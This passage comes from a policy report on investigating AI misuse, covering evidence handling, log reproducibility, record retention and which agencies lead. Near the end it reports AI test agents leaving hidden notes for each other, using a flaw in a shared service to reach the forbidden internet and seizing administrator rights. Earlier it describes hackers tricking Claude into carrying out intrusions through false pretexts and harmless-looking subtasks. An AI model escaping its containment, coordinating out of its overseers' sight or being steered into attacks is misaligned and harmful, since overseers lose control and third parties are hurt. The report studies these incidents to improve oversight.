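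Ivins submitted replacements in April 2002. One supposedly came from flask RMR-1029, but it tested negative for all four genetic mutations that the FBI used to trace the letters. In late 2006 the FBI retrieved Keim's copy of the rejected February sample from the same flask, and it contained all four. The Justice Department took the difference as a sign that Ivins had deliberately submitted the wrong material, and it concluded that he had carried out the attacks alone. He died in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

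#### The 2011 review

To find out whether an honest sample from the flask could have tested negative, the FBI had scientists sample it 30 more times. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had commissioned, counted the results:

| Mutations detected | Samples out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Four | 16 |
| Three | 8 |
| Two | 5 |
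| One | 1 |
| None | 0 |

The Justice Department's summary had said no sample showed fewer than three, and the department later corrected it. The council then asked how often a genuine sample might show none. If p is that probability, the chance of seeing no such sample in 30 attempts is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.095, so p is unlikely to be higher than 9.5%. Both copies of Ivins's April sample had tested negative. If the two tests were independent, the chance of two negatives from genuine material is at most about 0.095 × 0.095, or 0.9%.

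The council found that the evidence strongly suggested the disputed sample did not come from the flask, but was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The 0.9% figure should be interpreted cautiously because the same people prepared both copies, so one mistake could have spoiled both. It is also the chance of getting such results if the sample was genuine, which is different from the chance that Ivins was honest.

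The National Research Council's main finding was that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were "consistent with" the flask as the source, which is the weakest term on the council's scale, below "suggest", "indicate" and "demonstrate". The council took no position on Ivins's guilt.

It also criticised the FBI for letting laboratories choose and send their own samples, since the sender might have been the attacker. Under normal custody standards, FBI agents would have collected them. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) shows that voluntary submission missed many samples. When the FBI searched three of the laboratories, it found 308 of the 1,059 usable samples that it eventually tested. One laboratory had sent in only three of its 71 samples.

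#### The 2014 review

GAO examined the tests and statistics more closely and found that scientists had generally validated the genetic tests and that they met the FBI's own criteria. But the FBI had no common framework for its four contractors, one of which skipped a key check, and did not say how confident anyone should be in the results. Repeated tests on undiluted material from the flask missed one of the mutations 43% of the time.

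The repository also contained 14 pairs of samples that came from the same stocks. Only three pairs gave identical results on all five tests (two of the tests looked for the same mutation). In one pair, one sample was positive on every test and the other negative on every test. The scientist who submitted them told GAO he had not followed the instructions for the negative one, although an FBI investigator was present.

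GAO also compared samples from laboratories with different links to the one that held the flask. The D mutation appeared in 6.6% of samples from laboratories that had received material directly from that laboratory, and in 6.7% of samples with no connection to it. Finding D in a sample was therefore weak evidence of the sample's origin. The other three mutations never appeared in the 119 unconnected samples, which supports the FBI's reasoning. GAO took no position on the FBI's conclusion about who was responsible. The FBI replied that the science had provided leads and was not the sole basis for its conclusion, according to Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014).

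An AI investigation can repeat most of these mistakes. A detective may discard a badly exported log that turns out to be the only one with the crucial message. It is better to label the fault and let a judge decide whether the log can be used. A developer that searches its own servers is in Ivins's position, since it may be choosing the evidence against itself. Section 2703 does not require an officer to be present when a company carries out a warrant. If the company might be at fault, police should ask for an outside examiner to watch the search or repeat it.

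### Why rerunning a prompt may not reproduce the answer

If investigators enter a suspect's prompt into the same chatbot, they will probably get a different answer, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. The developer may also have changed the model, its hidden instructions or its filters. The original answer may have drawn on earlier messages, saved memories or a web page that has since changed.

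Turning off a model's randomness does not guarantee that it will give the same answer twice. In 2025, engineers at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an openly available model 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. The servers were processing each request alongside a varying number of others, which slightly changed the rounding in the arithmetic. Once a single word differed, the rest of the answer could differ too. After the engineers rewrote the software, they got 1,000 identical answers, but the model ran more slowly.

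At NIST's workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that investigations of AI agents fail without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. This means saving everything that shaped the answer: the exact model, the full conversation, the hidden instructions, the settings, the filter version and whatever the tools returned. Few companies are likely to save all of this for every conversation, but they could save it automatically whenever a filter flags one.

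Failing to reproduce a model's answer is weak evidence that the model never gave it, unless the tester reruns the prompt many times. If a model answers a question about a poison only once in 200 tries on average, the chance that 100 reruns will all end in refusal is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The tester would need about 600 reruns to bring that chance down to 5%. A suspect could have got the answer on the first try or by asking repeatedly.

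A safety institute with the preserved model can estimate how often the model gives dangerous answers to this kind of prompt. Its specialists can judge whether the model's instructions would work and how much they add to published sources. If the developer has repaired the safeguard, the institute can compare the model before and after the repair.

Rerunning the preserved model cannot establish what it told a user in a particular conversation. Only a log, or a copy on the user's device, can show that. If the log is missing and the model gives a working method in 40% of reruns, the result is only "consistent with" the allegation, in the council's terms. A surviving log with a sound chain of custody is better evidence than the reruns, even if every rerun ends in refusal. Reruns also cannot show that the user followed the advice, or that the attack would have failed without it.

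The institute also has to confirm that it received the right model. A developer might supply a version with better safeguards by mistake, or to help its defense in a lawsuit. The developer should hash the model's files when it preserves the other evidence, and the institute should check the hash before testing. The testers should also first run prompts that have known results and are as similar as possible to the suspect's, and publish their error rate. The FBI's contractors had validated their genetic tests before they screened the anthrax repository, but only more realistic checks afterwards showed how often the tests missed a mutation.

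### Keeping records or deleting them

Investigators want logs kept for a long time because they often discover a crime late. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter eight months before the attack, and the search that found the source of the Oregon salmonella outbreak came about a year after the outbreak. Logs can also clear people, for example by showing that a frightening sentence came from a screenplay.

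AI developers could change how they store user data in ways that leave police with less evidence. In 2023, for example, Google announced that it would cut the default storage of users' location history from 18 months to three months and move the data to users' own devices. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could make it effectively impossible for Google to share the data with police.

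Privacy advocates answer that storing conversations attracts demands for them. Stanford CIS (2025) argues that the more data a company keeps, the more investigators can draw on, and quotes the digital rights lawyer Jen Lynch urging AI companies to limit what they collect. Government demands for OpenAI user data have risen steeply, according to the company's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024 and late 2025 and the early 2026 figures in its *Trust & transparency*.

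| Period | Requests for account records | Requests for conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total grew from 71 to 794 in a year and a half. That is still tiny compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT, and some of the growth must come from the product's popularity. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations and one of the ten emergency requests.

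Civil litigants, as well as police, seek AI developers' records. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The order to keep new logs ended that September, but the case led to a further order to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* contrasts this with virtual private network (VPN) services that keep no logs. One of them, Windscribe, had nothing to give a Greek court about a user accused of a crime, and the case against its chief executive collapsed. Privacy advocates regard that as a success, though keeping no logs can also prevent police from identifying a suspect.

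Preservation requests draw particular criticism because no judge approves them. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, describes a case in which investigators froze someone's emails and took nine months to return with a warrant. It says investigators regularly freeze accounts in case they want them later. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court held that preservation requests were not a seizure, because the user could still use the account and the government could not yet read it. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, law professor Orin Kerr objects that this reasoning would let the government have any provider copy everyone's entire account. He argues in The Volokh Conspiracy that a company copying files on the government's orders is acting for the government, so the constitutional limits on seizures should apply.

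Kerr has the better argument about principle, since it is hard to call a copy the company's own decision when it exists only because the police asked for it. The court's point about harm is also strong, because nobody reads the copy unless a judge later agrees. The available figures do not show how often police have account data preserved without following up. Anthropic received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, and only two requests for conversations in the second half of 2025, but these numbers are too small to draw conclusions from.

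Keeping everything for years and deleting everything within days are both poor answers to the problem of late discovery. Companies usually compromise by keeping flagged conversations longer than others, but this still means storing the messages of many innocent people. In the invented example used earlier for referrals, the software correctly flagged 450 dangerous users a year and wrongly flagged about 500,000 others. A company that kept every flagged conversation for two years would hold the private messages of about a million harmless people to keep those of 900 dangerous ones.

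The company could instead keep only the conversations that its reviewers thought worth referring under the loose rule. It would hold conversations from about 10,000 harmless people and 720 dangerous ones. This would reduce the intrusion a hundredfold and lose a fifth of the useful evidence, though the real proportions are unknown. The company could delete the rest on its normal schedule and store the retained conversations separately, where only a few staff could open them. A preservation request would extend the retention period for a named account, and deletion would resume if no warrant arrived before the request expired.

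## Deciding who leads when duties conflict

Once a developer has secured the records, it has to decide whether to close the suspect's account, warn the public, repair the model and talk to regulators. Each step protects someone but can interfere with another organization's work. Police, accident investigators and financial regulators have rules for several such conflicts, but those rules were not written for AI developers.

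### Ban the account or keep watching

A developer usually wants to close a dangerous account at once. Any further answer could help the attacker, and victims will later ask why the company kept serving someone it knew was a threat. Detectives and intelligence officers may prefer to leave the account open, because an unsuspecting user can reveal accomplices and targets.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate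 security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation reached. It banned accounts as it identified them, told affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities as it gathered useful intelligence. The first ban may have alerted the hackers, who could then have opened new accounts or switched to another company's model. Anthropic might have learned more by waiting until it could close every account together, but Claude would have kept attacking real networks in the meantime, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

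The bans could not undo break-ins that had already succeeded. In one example Anthropic describes, Claude created a hidden account in the victim's system that the hackers could use to get back in. There was also evidence that the hackers had passed their access on to other teams. Anthropic's notice helped those victims more than its bans did, since only they could find and remove any hidden accounts.

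Anthropic did not publish which authorities it called, on which days, or whether any of them asked it to leave an account open. Banning accounts quickly looks right for an attack in progress, but outsiders cannot tell what intelligence the authorities lost as a result.

Police have sometimes let crimes continue while they investigated. For about two weeks in 2015, the FBI ran Playpen, a child abuse site it had seized, from a government server to identify its visitors. Hundreds of arrests followed, but visitors kept exchanging images of abuse on the site while the FBI ran it.

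A sensible default would be for the AI developer to close the account unless the police ask in writing for it to stay open, give a date when the request expires, and agree that the developer can make the account harmless in the meantime. For example, the developer could let the conversation continue while a stricter filter blocks anything that would help an attack. This would work for somebody asking how to make a poison, but it would have failed in the espionage case, where each task looked innocent and the filter would have had little to block.

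Watching an account also raises legal problems. Police generally need a wiretap order to read messages as they arrive, which is harder to get than a search warrant. A developer may monitor its own service to protect it, but if it keeps an account open only because the police asked, defence lawyers can argue that it was searching on the government's behalf.

A new federal programme offers one model for supervising this kind of work. According to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), President Trump directed the National Coordination Center on 12 August 2026 to let vetted American cybersecurity companies surveil and disrupt foreign criminal organisations, with approval and oversight from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The programme targets criminal gangs, so it may not cover a state's spies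 or a poisoner acting alone.

### Separate leads for separate jobs

The same conflict arises in ordinary hacking cases, where the FBI wants to study the intruder and the victim's technicians want to remove them. The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), better known as Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), gives each part of the response its own lead instead of appointing one commander.

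| Part of the response | Lead under PPD-41 | Closest equivalent in AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and stopping the attacker | Justice Department, through the FBI | Investigating the user |
| Helping victims secure their systems | Department of Homeland Security, through what is now CISA | Warning and protecting the people or organisations the user targeted |
| Supplying intelligence | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Tracing links to a foreign state, or to accounts at other developers |
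| Running the victim's own recovery | The victim organisation | Repairing the safeguards |

In a significant incident, the lead agencies meet in a coordination group, which can include the affected company. No agency can give orders to another, but the group can refer disputes to White House officials. The arrangement lets the FBI and CISA work at the same time, but it does not settle in advance whether to watch an intruder or remove them.

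An AI developer fits badly into this scheme because PPD-41 treats the private company involved as the victim. In the espionage case, the victims were the organisations that the hackers attacked, and Anthropic had supplied the tool. None of the scheme's four parts covers examining the tool. The American safety institute would be the natural lead for that job, but it lacks the staff and powers. PPD-41 also applies only to cyber incidents, so it does not cover a shooting or poisoning planned with a chatbot.

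PPD-41 appears to still be in force, though its future is uncertain. An executive order on infrastructure left it out of an earlier review of response policies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the administration later planned to re-examine the directive's lead agencies and coordination structures.

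Other bodies have also taken on parts of the work. An executive order issued with the new cyber strategy called for an operational cell in the National Coordination Center to coordinate federal action against cyber-enabled crime (EDUCAUSE Review, *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*). In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also became acting national cyber director (Geller 2026, *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director*). Clayton already led the Super Intelligence Force, so one official now heads both the intelligence part of the response and the White House's cyber office. This could speed up decisions, but it could also tilt them towards watching an attacker, since intelligence agencies gain the most from doing so.

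### Warn the public or protect the case

Detectives often want to keep an incident secret until they have made an arrest, but people who might be hurt and other developers whose models may have the same weakness want to know immediately. Officials in Salisbury made a similar choice between secrecy and disclosure, and they left no record of their decision.

American law requires companies to disclose data theft but lets law enforcement delay the disclosure. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to report a cyberattack publicly within four business days of deciding that the attack is important to investors. The company can wait only if the Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second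 can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary cases involving national security, a final delay can add up to 60. AT&T received two delays in 2024, after hackers copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It announced the theft in July, 12 weeks after learning of it.

The health privacy rules make it easier for law enforcement to delay notice. A hospital must postpone telling patients about a data breach if a law enforcement official says that telling them would impede a criminal investigation. If the official puts this in writing and specifies a period, the hospital must wait that long. If the official says it only orally, the hospital must write down who said it and can wait no more than 30 days.

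A similar rule for AI would let the police ask a developer to delay a public notice until a set date, in a request signed by a named officer. The company could not grant itself the delay, so it could not use a criminal investigation as an excuse for keeping quiet. The signed request would also leave the kind of record that was missing in Salisbury.

The rule would have little effect now, however, because developers have no general duty to tell the public about misuse. The state laws require them to report incidents to officials, so a company can keep misuse from the public without anyone's permission.

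Delay can also do more harm in an AI case than in a data breach. Once thieves have copied a database, the theft is over, although delay leaves customers less time to protect themselves. A trick that gets a model to explain how to make a poison keeps working for other users until someone fixes the model. Any power to delay should therefore cover only the public announcement, leaving the developer free to fix the model and warn people in danger. Anthropic did roughly this in the espionage case. It told victims and authorities during the investigation, then published a general account two months after detecting the attack, without naming the targets.

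### Fix the model or keep it unchanged

Engineers want to fix the weakness in a model immediately, but the safety institute and the police want to study the version the suspect used. The suspect's lawyers may want to study it too, because they might argue that the chatbot encouraged their client.

Air crash investigators have a rule for the same problem. Until they take charge of the wreckage, nobody may move it except to free injured or trapped people, prevent further damage to the wreckage, or protect the public. Anyone who moves it must, if possible, first record its position with notes, sketches and photographs. A developer's task is easier because it can save a copy of the model and its settings, then repair the live service within hours.

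Some difficulties remain even with a good copy:

- An AI agent that is still working may lose its temporary memory when somebody shuts it down. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA puts collecting evidence and shutting down unwanted activity in the same response stage, so staff should practise doing both within minutes.
- A suspect whose trick suddenly stops working may guess why. If lives are at risk from other users, the repair should go ahead anyway, but the developer should tell the police first.
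- The saved copy still has the weakness. The company has to store it where only a few people can run it, and a safety institute that tests it needs similar protection.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence removes much of the legal reason for leaving a dangerous model unrepaired. Company lawyers may also fear that a quick repair will look like an admission of fault, but under the rule, victims generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent or that its product was defective. They can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was possible if the company denies it.

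### When police take priority over safety investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes to find their causes, whereas the FBI looks for someone to prosecute. They clashed after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The FBI suspected a bomb or a missile, and the NTSB could not at first interview witnesses itself. The FBI closed its investigation in November 1997 without finding evidence of a crime. The NTSB concluded in 2000 that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, most likely because of an electrical fault.

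Later that year, Congress added a rule to the law for deciding which agency leads. The NTSB must give the FBI priority if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, determines that circumstances reasonably indicate that an intentional criminal act may have caused the crash. That standard is much lower than proof. The NTSB can continue its own investigation, and it must preserve evidence of a suspected crime even before the FBI takes over.

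The tie-breaker works in aviation partly because few crashes are deliberate. In AI misuse, a person has by definition tried to do harm, so the same wording would nearly always make the safety institute wait for the police. It would make more sense to divide the evidence. The police could have priority over the suspect, the witnesses and the seized devices, while the safety institute tested a copy of the model from the first day.

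The aviation rule also relies on a safety investigator with the power to demand records, which the NTSB has but the American and British AI safety institutes lack. Because the rule covers only intentional crimes, it would not settle who leads when prosecutors suspect a developer of carelessly ignoring a warning.

### Speak to a regulator or prepare a defence

A regulator wants the developer to explain an incident soon enough to prevent another like it. The developer's lawyers want to say little until they have checked the facts, because a mistaken first account may be used against the developer in court. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faced a privacy commissioner's order, a lawsuit by the province and claims from victims while police were still investigating the attack.

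American authorities can pursue a company in civil and criminal cases at the same time, known as parallel proceedings. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Food and Drug Administration had sent a company written questions in a civil case, and prosecutors later charged two of its executives with crimes. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, noting that the executive who answered the questions could have invoked the right against self-incrimination but did not. The Court left open whether the result would differ if the government brought a civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution.

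In American law, only people have the right against self-incrimination. A company has to answer a valid demand, if necessary by appointing somebody who can do so without incriminating themselves. The developer therefore has to hand over a warning that a safety engineer saw and dismissed, even though the engineer may refuse to answer questions.

Legal privilege gives companies narrow protection. It covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) the Supreme Court applied it to what employees tell their company's lawyers. It does not cover the underlying facts, so a chat log does not become privileged because a lawyer has read it. Most federal appeals courts also hold that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to the government, including a regulator, can no longer withhold it from people who sue.

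#### Why the developer needs separate teams

A developer may be a witness to the user's crime, a responder trying to limit the harm, and a defendant. If one group of staff handles all three roles, its urgent technical notes get mixed up with legal advice. Courts may then order the company to disclose the advice, or its lawyers may try to withhold facts that the police need.

After thieves stole card details from Target in 2013, the retailer ran one investigation to understand the breach for business purposes and another to help its lawyers advise it. In 2015 a federal court let Target withhold most of the disputed documents from the second investigation. Capital One, by contrast, relied on a single report by the security firm Mandiant after its 2019 breach, and shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. A court ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers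 who were suing, because the company would have commissioned a similar one for ordinary business reasons.

An AI developer's response team would close accounts, keep the logs, fix the model and give facts to the police and the safety institute. Outside lawyers and their own technical experts would prepare the defence, working from copies of the same records. Somebody who had no part in the original decisions should supervise the search for evidence, because the reviewers and managers who decided not to call the police are witnesses. Company lawyers should also tell those reviewers and managers that they represent the company, not the employees, who may need their own lawyers.

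Separating the response team from the defence lawyers has drawbacks. Small developers may not have enough people for two teams, and everything the response team writes is likely to reach the victims' lawyers. More seriously, staff may wait for legal approval in an emergency. Companies should decide in advance that the response team can pass on facts needed to save lives without consulting the defence lawyers.

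Regulators can also make it safer for people to speak candidly. Victims cannot use the NTSB's official reports as evidence in lawsuits over a crash, although they can generally use the underlying facts. In Britain, witnesses at the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people, were promised in 2020 that prosecutors would not use their spoken evidence against them. A similar promise would help a safety institute learn why reviewers had missed a threat, but the police would have to agree to it first, since they might lose evidence against a company's staff.

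### Overlapping regulators in the Grok case

Several countries tried to deal with the same misuse of Grok in January 2026. Users had discovered that they could upload photographs of real people and tell Grok to undress them. At least 23,000 of the resulting images on the social network X were child sexual abuse material, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

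Governments acted within days, but separately. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok, according to Reuters (2026). Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images, India demanded compliance reports, French authorities raided X's Paris offices, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. It also reports that xAI then blocked such images only where they were illegal. A person's protection therefore depended on the law where the user was.

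Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, X said it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images, according to Ofcom (2026). The timing suggests pressure worked to some extent, though nobody can separate the effect of Ofcom's investigation from that of the bans and public anger.

The British investigation also exposed a gap in the law. Ofcom could investigate X, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service over the creation of illegal images, because the Online Safety Act did not cover one-to-one chatbots of that kind, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, ran a parallel investigation, and neither regulator was in charge of the other.

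In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, partly because X had fixed a problem with its age checks and partly to speed up the investigation. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued provisional findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to have the service blocked. Companies under investigation get some confidentiality. In response to a freedom of information request about X's response to its enquiries, Ofcom cited an absolute exemption, which public interest arguments cannot override.

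The EU has a clearer rule on who leads. Once the European Commission opens formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, national regulators can no longer enforce it against the same suspected breaches, according to the law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The Commission opened its investigation of X on 26 January (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The regulator in Ireland, where X has its EU base, helped prepare the case and remained associated with it, EUbusiness reported.

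This rule prevents duplication, but the case was still slow. Vergnolle found it unresolved in December, when a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. She argues that the law required X to assess Grok, but none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned it. She thinks the Commission should enforce its existing rules before anybody relies on new ones. The delay supports her point about slow enforcement, but it is harder to judge whether the new ban was unnecessary, since banning the tool itself would spare regulators from arguing about how closely Grok was connected to X.

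The Commission's rule is also limited to regulators enforcing the Digital Services Act. French prosecutors could still run their criminal inquiry alongside the Commission's case, so X faced parallel proceedings in Europe as well.

### When an incident should go international

The framework that Gomez and colleagues tested on ten incidents is meant to identify cases that one country cannot handle alone. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, set it out as a sequence of eight checks:

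1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope? Military use, for example, is not.
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control? If so, escalate immediately, without waiting for proof of harm.
4. Should assessors judge the incident alone or as part of a pattern?
5. How severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
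6. If the harm is not severe enough alone, must countries act together to stop it spreading?
7. Has it caused irreversible harm that reaches beyond the country affected?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

The espionage campaign would probably qualify at the sixth check because its targets were in several countries. Whether the Grok images qualify would depend on the fourth. Someone needs the information to carry out these checks, but a developer sees only its own users, and Gomez and Machado acknowledge that some state influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems.

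Just Security proposes a network of national safety institutes, including China's, with a binding commitment to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses a border. Countries would also sign notification agreements that oblige each to respond with whatever powers it has. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, thinks rapid-response teams are most feasible among allies that already share intelligence. Both proposals would give the safety institutes a much bigger role in emergencies than they have now.

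Anthropic's case is a good reason to limit some exchanges to allies, because a network that included China would have sent the company's findings to the government it accused of sponsoring the attack. But leaving China out would be a serious mistake if somebody had used AI to make a contagious pathogen. Reports about pathogens should probably go to everyone, and reports about state-linked hacking to a smaller group.

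Chatham House also recommends drafting agreements before a crisis. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of certain refrigerant gases. A full draft had been ready for years, so governments could act on it once they were willing. Drafting AI notices in advance would be useful too, although governments would still have to be willing to act on them. Chatham House wants governments to prepare emergency powers as well, such as the power to restrict a system temporarily. Specific triggers would activate these powers, and courts could review their use.

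### Who leads today

The police or prosecutors lead the criminal case everywhere. Responsibility for the model is much less clear.

| Task | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating the user | Local police, or the FBI for federal crimes | Local police, with national units for terrorism and serious cybercrime | Police and prosecutors in each member state |
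| Helping victims of hacking | CISA | National Cyber Security Centre | National cyber response teams |
| Protecting health after a poisoning or outbreak | State and local health departments, with CDC's help | UK Health Security Agency and its counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | National health authorities |
| Deciding whether the model stays in use | Usually the developer, unless a court intervenes | Usually the developer | The developer, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
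| Settling a dispute between police and a regulator | No one named for AI | No one named for AI | No one named for AI |

In the United States, PPD-41 and the FBI's procedure with CDC cover hacking and suspected biological attacks reasonably well, but they do not cover the AI model involved. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that no federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Federal cyber agencies are also under strain. Leiserson's testimony to two House subcommittees, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), called on Congress to "shore up our institutions".

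Britain's protocol for deaths at work is a useful precedent. The police lead while they are considering manslaughter or another serious offence, and can then hand over to the Health and Safety Executive or another safety regulator. Both sides agree to share evidence and keep each other informed. An AI version would need to specify which regulator takes over from the police, and some standalone chatbots may have no suitable regulator.

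The EU has a regulator, the AI Office, with powers over the model, but no police force that can make arrests. Europol, the EU's police agency, supports national investigators, and member states can form a joint team when a case crosses borders. If a national prosecutor wanted a model left running and the AI Office wanted it withdrawn, the AI Act contains no rule on whose view should prevail.

Until legislators settle such disputes, the police, regulators and developers could agree in a memorandum of understanding who decides. For example, a senior police officer could decide whether an account stays open for up to 48 hours, while the developer could still block dangerous answers. The agreement could not override a regulator's legal powers or a court order. Without an agreement, the developer will usually decide, because it controls the account and the model, even though it may also be a defendant.

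## After-action reviews and joint exercises

Police, regulators and developers can agree in advance on who decides what, but they won't know whether the agreement works until they use it. They can learn from real incidents through after-action reviews and from invented ones through exercises. An after-action review is a structured account of what happened, why, and what should change. The US Army developed the method for training in the 1970s, and emergency agencies later adopted it. Reviewers look beyond whether somebody broke the law, the question at a trial, and try to explain why competent people made a bad decision that seemed sensible at the time.

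### How reviewers work

A thorough review has six steps:

1. Build one timeline. Every organisation hands over its records, and the reviewers convert all the times to one time zone. Beside each event they note what each organisation knew at that moment, so that they don't blame people for ignoring facts that emerged later. If two accounts conflict, they keep both.
2. Look for causes. If a model gave a dangerous answer, reviewers ask why the filter missed it, whether anyone saw an alert, and whether that person had the authority to act.
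3. State findings, each with its evidence and a level of confidence.
4. Make recommendations that somebody can test. "Improve communication" fails this standard, while "reach the police duty officer within 15 minutes of confirming a threat" meets it.
5. Give each recommendation an owner and a deadline.
6. Check that the change happened. Somebody other than the owner should do this.

Organisations often fail to check whether they have acted on the lessons of an exercise. In October 2016 Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which produced 22 detailed lessons. The National Audit Office later found that the government had fully dealt with only eight of them by June 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic was already under way. Ministers published the exercise report in October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a leaked copy.

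American transport safety has a better system for following up on recommendations. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply formally within 90 days. The board cannot force anyone to comply, but it keeps a public record of whether it finds each response acceptable, so anyone can see who refused.

### Who should write the review

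| Author | Access to evidence | Independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Low | Its managers and lawyers decide what to publish |
| Outside evaluator invited by the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | Moderate | The developer can limit the questions and remove details |
| Government auditor | Strong inside government, usually weak inside private companies | High | It may stay away from a live criminal case |
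| Public inquiry | Can compel witnesses and documents | High | It can take years |

OpenAI's letter to Canada about Tumbler Ridge was in effect a short review by the developer alone, and readers had to take its account of the decision on trust. GAO could question officials freely about the anthrax attacks but left out the FBI's investigation. British public inquiries have the strongest powers. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, they cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but they must not hold back a finding because readers might infer liability from it. Lord Hughes's inquiry, though, published its report more than seven years after Dawn Sturgess died, and an AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times in that period.

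The United States briefly had a Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, made up of government officials and industry experts. The board examined how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email on Microsoft's servers, and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in. It also repeatedly questioned Microsoft about a blog post explaining how the hackers had probably obtained a crucial key. Microsoft had stopped believing that explanation months before it corrected the post. Without the board, the mistaken explanation might have remained the standard account.

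The Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to demand documents, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

When the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates an aircraft accident, it invites the manufacturer to take part as a "party" and supply engineers. It excludes lawyers and insurers, and its own staff write the analysis and findings. Reviewers of AI incidents will need a similar arrangement, because few outsiders understand a developer's systems well enough to know which records to request.

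### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident so far is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It was a malfunction, not misuse by a customer, but it is a rare chance to compare reviews of the same events because OpenAI, Hugging Face, two outside research groups and the state of California have all published accounts of it.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they had access to Artifactory, a shared service for installing software.

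Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of them before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board they built. The timeline below comes mainly from the technical report OpenAI published alongside that summary.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
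|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for each other in Artifactory and used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
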